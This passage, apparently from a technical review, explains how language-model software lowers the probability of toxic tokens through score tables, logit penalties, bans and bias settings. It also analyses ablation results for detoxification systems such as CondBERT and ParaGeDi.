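This is the counting method, with a floor at zero. For "stupid", the share would be 91/102 = 0.89 and the score again 2.11. The regression weights are in a separate file, which covers 88,519 whole words and helps to locate the rude words in the original sentence. According to a note in the code, the code reproduces both files accurately, so the English program's token scores come from counting. The Russian program may have used regression weights instead.

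The floor prevents any token from getting a bonus for being typical of neutral text. The neutral sentences come from discussions among Wikipedia editors, so without the floor the program would probably favour words about sources and edits. Tokens that appear in neither set also score 0.

The scores also reflect any biases in the classifier used to select the data. Dale and colleagues split toxic comments into sentences and kept those that their own toxicity classifier labelled toxic. If the classifier relied on single words, as such classifiers tend to, the counts will exaggerate how toxic those words are.

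The programmers evidently noticed the problem with "you", because one line of the code is meant to set its score to 0. Another is meant to give the full stop, the comma and the hyphen a score of 3, to discourage "meaningless tokens". Both lines change only a temporary copy of the table entries they select, so neither works and "you" keeps the score the counts gave it. This could matter because the code multiplies the scores by 10 when it reproduces the published results. A score of 0.40 would then reduce the probability of "you" relative to a token with a score of 0 by a factor of about 55.

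### Learning the scores with the language model

Another approach learns the table as a correction to a language model's own predictions. It goes back to Eisenstein, Ahmed and Xing (2011), in *Sparse Additive Generative Models of Text*, who described each class of documents by how far its word frequencies depart from a common background:

$$p(w \mid y) \propto e^{\,m_w + \eta_{y,w}}$$

Here $m_w$ is the logarithm of the word's background frequency, and $\eta_{y,w}$ is the deviation for class $y$. The model is designed to set most deviations to zero, especially those of rare words. When it sorted newsgroup posts into twenty groups using a vocabulary of 50,000 words, at least 90% of the deviations were zero. With little training data, its accuracy was more than ten percentage points higher than that of a standard model that gave each class its own full set of word probabilities.

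The background in that model is the same at every position. Ghosh, Chollet and colleagues (2017), in *Affect-LM*, replaced it with the predictions of a neural network that reads the preceding words, and added a term for emotion:

$$p(w \mid \text{context}, e) \propto e^{\,u_w(\text{context}) \,+\, \beta\, V_w \cdot g(e)}$$

The vector $e$ has five entries, each 0 or 1, for positive emotion, anger, sadness, anxiety and negative emotion in general. $V_w$ is a list of numbers that the model learns for each word, $g$ is a small network, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the emotion term. During training, a hand-made dictionary of emotional words determines $e$ from the context. For example, "I will fight in the war" sets the entries for anger and negative emotion to 1. A user who wants angry text sets $e$ directly. For a given $e$, $V_w \cdot g(e)$ is a single number for each word, the same in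 every context. The model therefore contains 32 fixed tables of word scores, one for each combination of the five entries.

Gehman and colleagues cut this down to toxicity. Their "vocabulary shifting" uses a label $t$ with two entries, one for toxic and one for non-toxic, and a matrix $W$ with two numbers for every token in GPT-2's vocabulary:

$$\text{new logits} = \text{GPT-2's logits} + \beta\, W t$$

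Gehman and colleagues trained $W$ on the most toxic 2% and the least toxic 2% of a large collection of web pages, about 152,000 documents each. The two groups had average Perspective toxicity scores of 0.59 and 0.02. Training adjusted $W$ to lower the usual prediction loss and kept GPT-2 frozen. Setting $t$ to "non-toxic" selects one column of $W$, which works as a fixed table in which toxic tokens have low numbers instead of high ones.

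Unlike counts, these numbers measure how much more or less often a token occurs than GPT-2's probabilities predict. The loss is lowest when, for each label, the model's total expected uses of a token equal its actual uses. Suppose "crap" occurs 10 times in the non-toxic documents, where GPT-2's probabilities add up to 15 expected uses. The learned number is then about ln(10/15) = −0.41. If it occurs 500 times in the toxic documents, against 400 expected uses, the number there is about ln(500/400) = 0.22. The two columns differ by 0.63, whereas the counts alone would give ln(501/11) = 3.82. GPT-2's probabilities, which depend on the surrounding words, already account for most of the difference, so the table holds only the remainder.

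This should keep the score of "you" small, since the context usually makes clear whether "you" is coming. But it leaves out the part of a rude word's toxicity that a toxic context makes predictable, and a penalty is most needed in those contexts. That may be partly why Gehman and colleagues tripled the scores when they generated text.

### Reading scores out of a network

A trained network may already contain a usable table. At its last layer, a language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers $h$. It computes each token's logit by multiplying $h$ with a list of the same length, $v_w$, that belongs to the token, and adding up the products (there is usually a rescaling step in between). If researchers can find a direction $d$ in which $h$ moves as a text becomes more toxic, they can apply the same operation to the direction:

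$$s_w = v_w \cdot d$$

The result says how much each token's logit rises as the internal state moves one step in the toxic direction.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) found such directions in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, a study of preference training, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another. They fed 561,808 of Jigsaw's comments, labelled toxic or not, to four language models. For each model, they averaged the last layer's numbers over all positions in each comment and trained a linear classifier on the averages. All four classifiers were more than 91% accurate, and they took $d$ for each model from its classifier's weights.

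Most of the highest-scoring tokens were swear words. But the top six for Llama-3.1-8B included "en", "iyah" and "kommen" (German for "to come"), and the top token for Gemma-2-2B was "rungsseite", a fragment of German. Perhaps this is because the classifier learned to recognise toxic text that the model had read, while the readout concerns the token the model would write next. Subtracting a multiple of the direction from GPT-2's last layer cut the output's average toxicity, as measured by Detoxify, from 0.545 to 0.310, so the direction does track toxicity. But Yang and colleagues used the readout only to check their directions, and six tokens are weak evidence about the scores of the other tens of thousands. Anyone who wanted to use the scores as penalties would have to inspect and clean them first.

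### Lists written by people

A hand-made list gives each listed word a score of 1 and everything else a score of 0. Gehman and colleagues used a public one, the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words". People making such a list can use their judgement to leave out "you", and they can add rare insults without any counting. However, the scores have no degrees, so a mild word like "crap" gets either 1, like the worst slur, or 0, like a harmless word.

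No list is complete either. Dementieva and colleagues point out that people coin new insults and add prefixes and suffixes to old ones, which is a serious problem in Russian, where one word can have many endings. They added the dictionary form of each word to their list and converted the words of every input sentence to dictionary forms. That works for searching a finished sentence, but a table for generation has to include every ending separately, because the model generates words with their endings.

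A program can also compile the list. CondBERT's code adds a word when $(a+0.5)/(b+0.5)$ exceeds 4. With the earlier counts, "stupid" scores 8.6 and is added, while "you" scores 1.5 and is not. A word with only two toxic uses and no neutral ones scores 5, so it is added too. According to a comment in the code, half of the 88,645 words in the vocabulary occur only once, so scores based on very few uses are common.

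### From words to tokens

Regression weights and hand-made lists usually apply to words, but a language model needs scores for tokens, and a word is not always a single token. Vellum's *What is Logit Bias and how to use it*, a guide from a company that sells tools for building on language models, shows how one OpenAI tokenizer handles "stupid". With a space in front, as in the middle of a sentence, the word is a single token (18754). Without the space, it is two tokens, "st" (267) and "upid" (16263).

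Vellum's recipe for banning the word gives all three tokens the strongest available penalty. This also suppresses "st", one of the most common tokens in the vocabulary, in every other word that the tokenizer builds from it. OpenAI's help page on adjusting logits warns about this side effect. But leaving the tokens unscored lets the model spell out the insult from harmless parts.

Counting tokens instead of words, as CondBERT's code does, partly solves the problem. Suppose "st" occurs 5,000 times in each collection as part of other words, plus 90 toxic and 10 neutral times in "stupid". Its score is ln(5091/5011) = 0.02. If "upid" hardly occurs outside "stupid", it scores 2.11. The model can then generate "st" with almost no penalty, but is penalised for completing the word with "upid". But a token shared more evenly between rude and innocent words gets a score in between, which is too low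 for the rude words and too high for the innocent ones.

Gehman and colleagues' word filter is more exact. It converts each banned word into its sequence of tokens and blocks only the token that would complete the sequence. For example, it would block "upid" after "st" but allow it everywhere else. But the filter has to check the preceding tokens, so it can't be a fixed table.

Capitals and leading spaces give one word several entries. "Stupid" can appear in lower case, with an initial capital or in full capitals, each with or without a leading space, which makes six strings with different tokens. A table built from counts needs separate evidence for each. If the full-capitals form is a single token that occurs once in the toxic text and never in the neutral text, it scores only ln 2 = 0.69, although it is surely at least as rude as the others. OpenAI's own example penalises "time" both with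 and without a leading space, but the word can still appear with different capitals or as a sequence of other tokens.

CondBERT avoids most of this, because its version of BERT converts all text to lower case, ignores spaces, and instead marks pieces that continue a word with "##". When the program searches a sentence for rude words and finds one at the start of a longer word, it treats the continuing pieces as rude too. This catches rude words with new endings, but if BERT splits "craps", the dice game, into "crap" and "##s", the program will mark it as rude.

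A table is also specific to one tokenizer. *Feedback on OpenAI API Documentation*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, notes that "time" was token 2435 for GPT-3 and became 1712 for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, while the form with a leading space went from 640 to 892. A developer who changes models can reuse scores for tokens with the same text, but has to compute new ones for words that the new tokenizer splits differently.

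## Lowering the predicted probability of toxic tokens

Once every token has a toxicity score, applying the penalty takes one subtraction per token. Let $u_i$ be the logit of token $i$ in the current context, $s_i$ its score in the fixed table, and $\lambda$ the penalty strength, which the developer chooses. The new logit is

$$u_i' = u_i - \lambda s_i$$

Softmax exponentiates the logits, so subtracting from a logit multiplies the probability by a factor. If $p_i$ is the token's original probability, the new one is

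$$q_i = \frac{p_i\, e^{-\lambda s_i}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_j p_j\, e^{-\lambda s_j}$$

Dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one again. These steps take almost no compute compared with running the model, whereas classifier-free guidance has to run the model twice.

Suppose the text so far is "this whole article is full of" and only three tokens can follow: "crap" with a logit of 6, "errors" with 4 and "holes" with 3. "Crap" has a toxicity score of 1 and the other two have 0, so the penalty on "crap" equals the penalty strength.

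| Penalty on "crap" | "crap" | "errors" | "holes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 11% | 4% |
| 3 | 21% | 58% | 21% |
| 6.3 | 1% | 72% | 27% |
| Infinite | 0% | 73% | 27% |

"Errors" is about 2.7 times as probable as "holes" in every row, because the penalty doesn't change the ratio between the probabilities of unpenalised tokens. The replacement therefore depends entirely on the context, and nothing in the formula preserves the meaning. Hugging Face's documentation page *Utilities for Generation* gives a harmless example. GPT-2 continued "In a word, the cake is a" with "bit of a mess". With "mess" on a list of forbidden words, it wrote "bit of a surprise", so the sentence was no longer a complaint.

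Banning a word amounts to giving the penalty infinite strength. As $\lambda$ grows, the factor $e^{-\lambda s_i}$ shrinks towards 0 for any token with a positive score and stays at 1 for tokens with a score of 0. Programs get the same result by setting the banned token's logit to minus infinity. Infinite strength suits a hand-made list with scores of 0 and 1. With a table of scores based on counts, it would also ban "you", which scored 0.40 in the earlier example. If the table also had negative scores, the model could generate only the token with the lowest score.

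In vocabulary shifting, Gehman and colleagues added three times a learned number to each token's logit. If that number were −0.41 for "crap", as in the earlier example, and 0 for the other two tokens, the logit of "crap" would fall by 1.23 and its probability after "full of" would fall from 84% to 61%. This gentle penalty reduced toxicity only modestly in their tests.

The factor $e^{-\lambda s_i}$ stands where an amplified class label had $p(c \mid x, w)^{\omega}$, but it is the same in every context.

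### How large the penalty has to be

The more probable the context makes a rude token, the larger the penalty needed to suppress it. A token with probability $p$ has log-odds of $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ against all the others, and if those others have toxicity scores of 0, a penalty lowers the log-odds by exactly its own size. "Crap" at 84% has log-odds of 1.7, and a probability of 1% corresponds to log-odds of −4.6, so pushing "crap" below 1% takes a penalty of about 1.7 + 4.6 = 6.3.

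In other contexts the same penalties do far more or far less:

| Rude token's probability before | After a penalty of 3 | After a penalty of 6.3 | Penalty needed to reach 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 83% | 15% | 9.2 |
| 84% | 21% | 1% | 6.3 |
| 50% | 5% | 0.2% | 4.6 |
| 10% | 0.6% | 0.02% | 2.4 |

A penalty of 3 is ample in the mildest of these contexts and nearly useless in the harshest, so no single strength suits them all. A strength high enough for the harshest context penalises harmless tokens with small positive scores too heavily. With the earlier scores of 2.11 for "stupid" and 0.40 for "you", a penalty of 9.2 on "stupid" requires a strength of about 4.4, which gives "you" a penalty of 1.7. If the model gave "you" a probability of 90% after "thank", the penalty would lower it to 61%.

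A class label can reduce the penalty needed, because its effect on the logits adds to the penalty's. In the earlier example, the label narrowed the lead of "crap" over "wrong" from 3.0 to 1.4. A penalty of just over 1.4 would then make "wrong" the more probable word, compared with just over 3.0 without the label. CondBERT combines the label and the penalty, though the label has less effect when the rest of the sentence is toxic.

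The required strength also depends on the decoding method. After "full of", "crap" scores 2 higher than "errors", so with greedy decoding any penalty above 2 switches the choice to "errors", and increasing the penalty further changes nothing. Sampling at the same strength would still produce "crap" 42% of the time.

### Why this is the best trade at a single step

Lowering the probability of toxic tokens moves the prediction away from the model's own, which reflects what is grammatical and apt in the context. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a new distribution $q$ has moved from the original $p$:

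$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_i q_i \ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

It is 0 if the two are identical and positive otherwise. A developer who wants a low expected toxicity score and a small divergence can look for the $q$ that minimises a weighted sum of both:

$$F(q) = \sum_i q_i s_i + \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

The solution is the penalised distribution, and the proof is short. Call that distribution $q^*$, so that $p_i e^{-\lambda s_i} = Z q^*_i$. Multiplying $F$ by $\lambda$ and merging the two sums gives

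$$\lambda F(q) = \sum_i q_i \ln\frac{q_i}{p_i e^{-\lambda s_i}} = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, q^*) - \ln Z$$

The term $\ln Z$ does not depend on $q$, and the divergence from $q^*$ reaches its minimum of 0 only when $q = q^*$, so no other distribution with the same expected toxicity score is closer to the model's own prediction. *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Self-Detoxifiers* (Ko, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives a result of the same form for scores that depend on the context.

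In the example, a penalty of 3 lowers the expected score from 0.84 to 0.21 at a divergence of 0.98. Moving all the freed probability to "errors" would give the same expected score, but at a divergence of 1.11. A ban lowers the expected score to 0 at a divergence of 1.86.

The formula gives the best trade-off only for the scores it is given. If the table wrongly gives "you" a positive score, the formula will suppress "you". The divergence also measures distance from the model's prediction, not how far a rewritten sentence departs from the original's meaning.

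### One step at a time, or the whole text

The proof covers a single token. A program that applies the penalty at every step does not sample from the texts the model would have written if it had to avoid toxicity throughout, even if "toxic" only means containing a listed word.

One step earlier in the example, the model has written "this whole article is". It continues with "full of" 60% of the time and finishes with "wrong" 40% of the time. None of these words is on the list, so banning "crap" has no effect until the model has already written "full of".

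| Ending | No ban | Ban applied at each step | Whole sentence conditioned on not containing "crap" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "full of crap" | 50.6% | 0% | 0% |
| "full of errors" | 6.9% | 43.9% | 13.9% |
| "full of holes" | 2.5% | 16.1% | 5.1% |
| "wrong" | 40.0% | 40.0% | 81.0% |

Conditioning the whole sentence discards the half of sentences that ended in "crap" and rescales the rest, which makes "wrong" by far the most common ending. The step-by-step ban still writes "full of" 60% of the time and then picks from words to which the model gave low probability. With a penalty of 3 instead of a ban, the step-by-step method writes "crap" in 13% of sentences, while reweighting whole sentences by the same factor would reduce that to 5%.

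The discrepancy comes from $Z$. A step-by-step penalty gives a text $x$ of $n$ tokens the probability

$$q(x) = p(x)\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{e^{-\lambda s(x_i)}}{Z(x_{<i})}$$

where $Z(x_{<i})$ is the normalising sum at position $i$. Reweighting whole texts uses the same factors $e^{-\lambda s(x_i)}$ but divides by one constant for all texts. $Z$ is small wherever the penalty removes most of the probability. With a ban it is 0.16 after "full of", and dividing by it makes "full of errors" 6.4 times as common as before. The two procedures agree if the product of these sums is the same for every text, which would require that no wording lead towards rude words more than another.

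Real text is not like that. Among the prompts that drew highly toxic text from every model they tested, Gehman and colleagues noticed innocuous ones that contained the beginnings of set phrases such as "full of". To condition on a clean text, the program would have to multiply each token's probability by the chance that the rest of the text stays clean:

$$p(w \mid x, \text{clean text}) \;\propto\; p(w \mid x)\; P(\text{rest stays clean} \mid x, w)$$

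That chance is 0.16 for "full of" and 1 for "wrong". A fixed table has no entry for it because it depends on what the model would write next. Estimating it requires some form of lookahead.

### The order of penalty, temperature and truncation

Developers usually combine the penalty with nucleus or top-k sampling, and the order affects the result. For example, if a program uses nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 after "full of" and truncates first, it keeps "crap" and "errors", which together have 96% of the probability, and discards "holes". A penalty of 3 then lowers the probability of "crap" to 27%. If the program applies the penalty first, truncation keeps all three tokens and "crap" gets 21%.

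With p = 0.8 the order matters much more. "Crap" alone has 84%, so truncation keeps nothing else. A finite penalty then has no effect, because the only remaining token gets a probability of 1 whatever its logit. A ban after truncation would leave no token to choose. A penalty is most necessary in contexts like this, so it should come before truncation.

Truncation after a penalty can also turn the penalty into a ban. With p = 0.9 and a penalty above about 3.9, the probability of "crap" falls below 10%, so the nucleus contains only the other two tokens and the program never writes "crap".

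Gehman and colleagues shifted the logits first and then sampled with p = 0.9. Ko and colleagues reweighted only the tokens that survived truncation, which saved time because their method has to score each candidate in its context. Looking up scores in a fixed table takes so little time that speed is no reason to accept the drawback of reweighting after truncation.

The order of steps also matters with temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, subtracting a penalty of 3 from the logit for "crap" and then dividing the logits by the temperature doubles the penalty, which gives "crap" a probability of 11%. Dividing first and then subtracting 3 gives it 71%. A penalty strength that works in one program may therefore fail in another that reverses the steps. vLLM, an open-source program for running language models on servers, first excludes forbidden words, then adds any adjustments to individual logits,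 then applies its penalties for repetition, and finally applies temperature and truncation.

### Penalties in beam search

Beam search ranks partial sentences by the sum of their tokens' log-probabilities. Hugging Face normalises the probabilities before applying penalties, but does not renormalise them afterwards unless a setting is turned on. Its documentation says renormalising is important because beam search compares sentences as though their scores were normalised.

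For a toxicity penalty, though, the default may be the better choice. Without renormalisation, and apart from any correction for length, a sentence's total is

$$\ln p(x) - \lambda \sum_i s(x_i)$$

This is the logarithm of the weight that the sentence gets when a program reweights whole texts. The search then looks for the best sentence under the whole-text criterion, whereas renormalising brings back the division by $Z$ at each step. In the earlier example of banning "crap", "full of errors" has a probability of 0.44 with renormalisation and beats "wrong" at 0.40, but without renormalisation it has only 0.07 and loses.

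The search can benefit only if "wrong" is still a candidate when the ban takes effect. A search that keeps two partial sentences would still have it, but one that keeps only one would already have chosen "full of". A wide beam can also fail if all its candidates share the same bad opening.

### Banning words made of several tokens

When a banned word spans several tokens, vLLM's code sets the logit of the last token to minus infinity only if the preceding tokens match the rest of the word. The word filter that Gehman and colleagues used follows the same rule.

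Blocking only the token that completes a toxic word spares harmless words, but it acts after the model has written the earlier tokens. If "stupid" is split into "st" and "upid", the context may make "upid" nearly certain after "st". The model must then pick another token, which may produce a different word or no word at all. A finite penalty may be too small to prevent the insult. If "upid" has a probability of 99% after "st", reducing that to 1% takes a penalty of 9.2, even if the whole insult was much less likely before the model wrote "st".

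Hugging Face offers a graded version called sequence bias, which adds a chosen amount to the score of a sequence's last token when that token would complete the sequence. For sequences of several tokens, the documentation advises using beam search, so that the program can abandon a half-written word, and also biasing the earlier tokens. Biasing the earlier tokens also affects harmless words that share them, a side effect that biasing only the last token avoids.

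The rule also matches only the exact token sequence, so it misses the same word if the model generates it as "st", "up" and "id". vLLM's code encodes each word with and without a leading space, to cover words in the middle of a text and at the start. But it adds the spaced form to the list only if it has as many tokens as the unspaced form. With the OpenAI tokenizer in Vellum's example, "stupid" is two tokens without the space and one with it. The code would therefore ban the rarer unspaced form and allow the spaced form, which is the one that normally occurs inside a sentence.

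The opposite mismatch occurs when one token covers several words. *Logit bias*, AI21 Labs' guide to its older Jurassic-2 models, gives the example of "a box of", which is a single token. A strong penalty on that token changed the continuation of "Life is like" from "a box of chocolates" to "riding a bicycle". A penalty on the token for "box" alone would not have applied to the "a box of" token.

### Logit bias and bad-word lists in current software

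Developers of language-model software call an adjustment to a token's logit a logit bias. It is a general-purpose setting that can raise or lower any token, so a toxicity penalty is a bias of $-\lambda s_i$. The main interfaces differ in what they accept:

| Interface | What the developer supplies | Size of the adjustment | Words of several tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, logit bias | Token numbers | −100 to 100 | Each token separately, in every context |
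| AI21 Labs, logit bias (Jurassic-2) | Tokens written as text | A positive or negative number | Each token separately, in every context |
| Hugging Face, sequence bias | Sequences of token numbers | A positive or negative number | Completing token only |
| Hugging Face, bad-word list | Sequences of token numbers | Minus infinity | Completing token only |
| vLLM, bad-word list | Words as text | Minus infinity | Completing token only |

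According to OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion*, the program adds the bias to the logits before sampling. Values between −1 and 1 should make a token somewhat less or more likely, and −100 should ban it. A bias of −1 divides a token's odds by 2.7, while −100 divides them by a number with 44 digits. Nearly all useful penalties lie in the weaker part of this range. Even at CondBERT's strength of 10, "stupid", which has a score of 2.11, would get a bias of only −21.

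Leading spaces are easy to get wrong. In one of Hugging Face's examples, a small model completes a sentence about the full name of somebody called Donald. A bias of −10 on "Trump" without a leading space has no effect, and the model still writes "Donald John Trump". With the space, the bias suppresses the word, but the model writes "Donald John Harper", which makes the sentence false.

A full table, with an entry for every scored token, is easiest to use on a model that the developer runs directly. Both open-source programs let developers insert their own function between the model and the sampling step. That function receives all the logits and can subtract $\lambda s_i$ from each.

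Commercial services are less dependable for this purpose. OpenAI now describes logit bias as a setting for "supported Chat Completions models" and warns that support for settings varies, particularly among newer reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Microsoft, which also hosts OpenAI's models, lists logit bias, temperature and nucleus sampling as unsupported on reasoning models in documentation from the period of o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI also recommends its Responses interface over Chat Completions for new projects, and it set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

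Chat Completions also has a moderation setting, which runs a separate classifier on the request and the model's output and can either score or block them. The classifier screens the text as a whole, so it doesn't depend on how the tokenizer splits a word. But it checks the output only after the model has written it, and it doesn't replace a blocked answer with a more polite one.

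## Rewriting toxic sentences with BERT, with and without the penalty

Dale and colleagues ran CondBERT, the rewriting program from earlier sections, on rude sentences with and without a token penalty. Their comparison is the clearest measurement of what such a penalty adds.

### How CondBERT edits a sentence

CondBERT replaces the words it takes to be rude and leaves the rest alone, so over 80% of tokens stay unchanged. It finds the rude words with the normalised weights of a bag-of-words classifier, which give each word in the sentence a score $s_i$. It marks every word that scores above a threshold:

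$$t = \max\!\left(0.2,\ \tfrac{1}{2}\max(s_1,\dots,s_n)\right)$$

The threshold rises with the score of the rudest word in the sentence, which keeps the program from marking too many words. Suppose "stupid" scores 0.9 and "crap" scores 0.4. In a sentence that contains both, the threshold is 0.45 and the program marks only "stupid". In a sentence with "crap" alone, the threshold is 0.2 and the program marks "crap". If the program doesn't mark a rude word, that word stays in the output however strong the penalty is, because the penalty applies only to replacements.

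BERT then predicts replacements. Wu and colleagues, whose labelled BERT was the starting point for CondBERT, hid words at random. Dale and colleagues select the rude words instead, and in their "full" model they leave those words visible. BERT predicts a replacement for "crap" with "crap" still in its input, which should favour words with a similar meaning. The program penalises toxic tokens among these predictions.

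The program can replace one rude word with several tokens. It builds these longer replacements with beam search and scores each by the harmonic mean of its tokens' probabilities. For example, two tokens with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 score 0.3, so they rank above a single token with a probability of 0.15. If the program multiplied the probabilities instead, the pair would score 0.12 and rank below the single token. The program then reranks the candidates by how close their embeddings are to the original word's.

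"Can someone please fix that crap?" became "can someone please fix that stuff?", which is an excellent result. In the complaint about the article, two words replaced one, giving "this whole article is considered incomplete".

### The test and the ablation

Dale and colleagues added the penalty because BERT kept proposing rude words despite its label embeddings, "apparently paying more attention to the context" than to the label. They tested the program on the 10,000 comment sentences that their own classifier rated most toxic. Most of these are probably blatant cases, which suits a method that works word by word.

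| System | Style accuracy | Similarity | Fluency | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CondBERT | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| ParaGeDi (a guided paraphraser) | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Mask and Infill (an earlier labelled BERT) | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Retrieval of a similar polite sentence | 0.93 | 0.33 | 0.84 | 0.26 |
| Ordinary paraphraser | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.11 |
| Translation into French and back | 0.06 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.04 |

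Dale and colleagues designed two of the programs, CondBERT and ParaGeDi, which scored much higher on J than everything else. The researchers removed parts of CondBERT one at a time, a procedure called an ablation, to find out which ones mattered.

| Version of CondBERT | Style accuracy | Similarity | Fluency | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Toxic tokens not penalised | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.33 |
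| One token per gap | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| No reranking by similarity | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Rude words hidden from BERT | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.50 |

(CondBERT's figures in the main comparison match the version that hides the rude words, so that is probably the version Dale and colleagues entered.)

Removing the penalty worsened the results most. The share of outputs that the classifier still labelled toxic rose from 9% to 43%, and J fell by 0.17, far more than the margin of error of about 0.004 in the main test. Reranking by similarity, which was meant to preserve meaning, made no difference to J.

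Similarity and fluency were both higher without the penalty, but mostly because of sentences that were still rude, where an insult left in place or replaced with a similar one keeps the similarity high. Multiplying the average similarity and fluency scores over all outputs gives about 0.65 without the penalty and 0.55 with it. The gap is smaller among the outputs judged non-toxic. Style accuracy counts as 0 or 1 for each sentence, so dividing J by style accuracy gives the average of similarity times fluency for those outputs, which is 0.33/0.57 = 0.58 without the penalty and 0.50/0.91 = 0.55 with it. This comparison is rough, because the two sets of non-toxic outputs contain different sentences, and the set produced with the penalty presumably includes harder ones.

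The ablation establishes that CondBERT needed its penalty, but it is much weaker evidence that context outweighs a class label, because the paper is inconsistent about whether CondBERT used a label at all. One passage describes class embeddings that seemed to have little effect on BERT, but the introduction says BERT needs no class-conditional training for this task, and the conclusion attributes all control of style to the toxicity classifier. If the tested version had no label, then 0.57 is what BERT achieves from context, and the result does not show how context compares with a label.

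The full model also leaves the rude word visible to BERT, so without a penalty BERT can propose the same word or a near synonym. The ablation can't separate this effect from the influence of the surrounding words. Dale and colleagues also didn't measure attention, the mechanism by which BERT weighs one position against another, so they were right to qualify their remark with "apparently".

The classifier that graded style was trained on Jigsaw's comments, which are also the source of the penalty's scores. Human graders later confirmed CondBERT's high style accuracy, but they did not grade the version without the penalty. With a gap of 34 points, they would probably have found a difference too, though perhaps a smaller one.

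### Plain and label-trained BERT in Russian

A cleaner test of the label would compare BERT with and without it and keep everything else the same. Dementieva and colleagues came close to this with their Russian version of CondBERT. They tested two BERT models on 10,000 toxic texts from two Russian social networks, running each model as it was and again after training it with label embeddings. They applied the toxicity penalty every time.

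| System | Label training | Style accuracy | Similarity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geotrend's BERT | No | 0.62 | 0.85 | 237 |
| Geotrend's BERT | Yes | 0.66 | 0.86 | 210 |
| DeepPavlov's BERT | No | 0.53 | 0.80 | 669 |
| DeepPavlov's BERT | Yes | 0.52 | 0.86 | 247 |
| Deleting listed words | – | 0.27 | 0.96 | 264 |

With the penalty in place, label training raised style accuracy by four points in one model and not at all in the other. On 10,000 texts, a four-point gain is too large to be sampling error, but the label may not have caused it. The same training also adapted BERT to the way people write on these networks, which could have raised or lowered the accuracy by itself.

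The DeepPavlov comparison is less informative than it looks, because that model came without the layer that turns BERT's internal state into word predictions. The plain version used random numbers there, and its perplexity of 669 reflects that. Replacements picked almost at random should rarely be insults, yet the classifier still judged 47% of the outputs toxic. Many of those toxic verdicts probably came from rude words that the program never marked or from the classifier's mistakes, which neither a label nor a penalty can fix. However, Dementieva and colleagues add that the program sometimes replaced one rude word with another.

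Neither study compared a labelled and an unlabelled BERT with the penalty switched off, which would show how far a label alone can counteract the context. The English study tested BERT without the penalty but left unclear whether it used a label, and the Russian study kept the penalty even when it removed the label.

### A label without a penalty

The nearest substitute is *Mask and Infill* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), which used label embeddings in BERT to turn positive restaurant and product reviews into negative ones and the reverse. It hides the words that carry the sentiment, so unlike the full CondBERT it can't copy them, and BERT fills the gaps using the opposite label. A classifier found the intended sentiment in only 43.5% of the rewritten Yelp reviews and 42.9% of the Amazon ones. These figures may still overstate the label's effect, since an unlabelled BERT would also have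 reversed some reviews by chance.

The training method probably explains this. During training, BERT restored the hidden words of each review given that review's true label, so the label and the remaining words nearly always agreed. Rewriting requires BERT to follow a label that contradicts the rest of the sentence, and the training data contained almost no such examples.

The remedy was a second stage of training in which BERT did get that practice. It filled the gaps under the opposite label, and a sentiment classifier judged the result. The training loss became

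$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{restore}} + \eta\,\big(-\log p(\text{target label} \mid \text{rewritten sentence})\big)$$

where $\eta$ sets the weight of the classifier's judgement. A chosen word is all or nothing and gives training no slope to follow, so the program passed the classifier a blend of candidate words in proportion to their probabilities. Accuracy rose to 97.3% on Yelp and 84.5% on Amazon, while overlap with human rewrites fell only slightly. The label embeddings could evidently control the output once something outside the ordinary prediction loss enforced them. CondBERT's penalty enforces politeness at the moment of generation instead, with no further training.

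Enforcement through training can also go wrong. When Dale and colleagues applied Mask and Infill to rude comments, it put "compelling" nearly everywhere, as in "can someone please fix that compelling?" and "its a very compelling name!" They think the model had learned to treat "compelling" as a mark of non-toxic style. Context had too little influence on these sentences, the opposite of the fault they found in BERT.

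### ParaGeDi and the strength of the label

ParaGeDi, the other program that Dale and colleagues built, writes the whole sentence anew. A paraphraser predicts each token from the original sentence $x$ and the draft so far. A separate GPT-2, trained on toxic and polite comments with a control code for each, supplies the label's factor from Bayes' rule, as in the earlier GeDi method. The program raises that factor to a power $\omega$:

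$$p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, c) \;\propto\; p_{\text{paraphraser}}(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)\; p(c \mid y_t, y_{<t})^{\omega}$$

The label's factor depends only on the draft, though strictly it should also depend on the original sentence. Leaving the original out lets the two models train separately, and only the paraphraser needs pairs of sentences. A toxicity classifier then picks the least toxic of ten finished candidates.

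| Version of ParaGeDi | Style accuracy | Similarity | Fluency | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model, label amplified | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Label not amplified ($\omega = 1$) | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| No final choice by the classifier | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| No upper bound on the label's factor | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.76 | 0.27 |

This ablation bears more directly on labels than CondBERT's does, because the label's influence comes from a separate model and a single number sets its strength. The ordinary paraphraser made 15% of sentences non-toxic. With the label weighted exactly as Bayes' rule prescribes, the figure was 56%, although choosing among ten candidates accounts for part of that increase. Amplifying the label raised it to 95%. The unamplified label still left 44% of sentences toxic, which fits the earlier arithmetic in which a rude context raises the insult's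 probability by more than the label lowers it. Paraphrasing makes this worse, because the output is meant to repeat what a rude sentence said.

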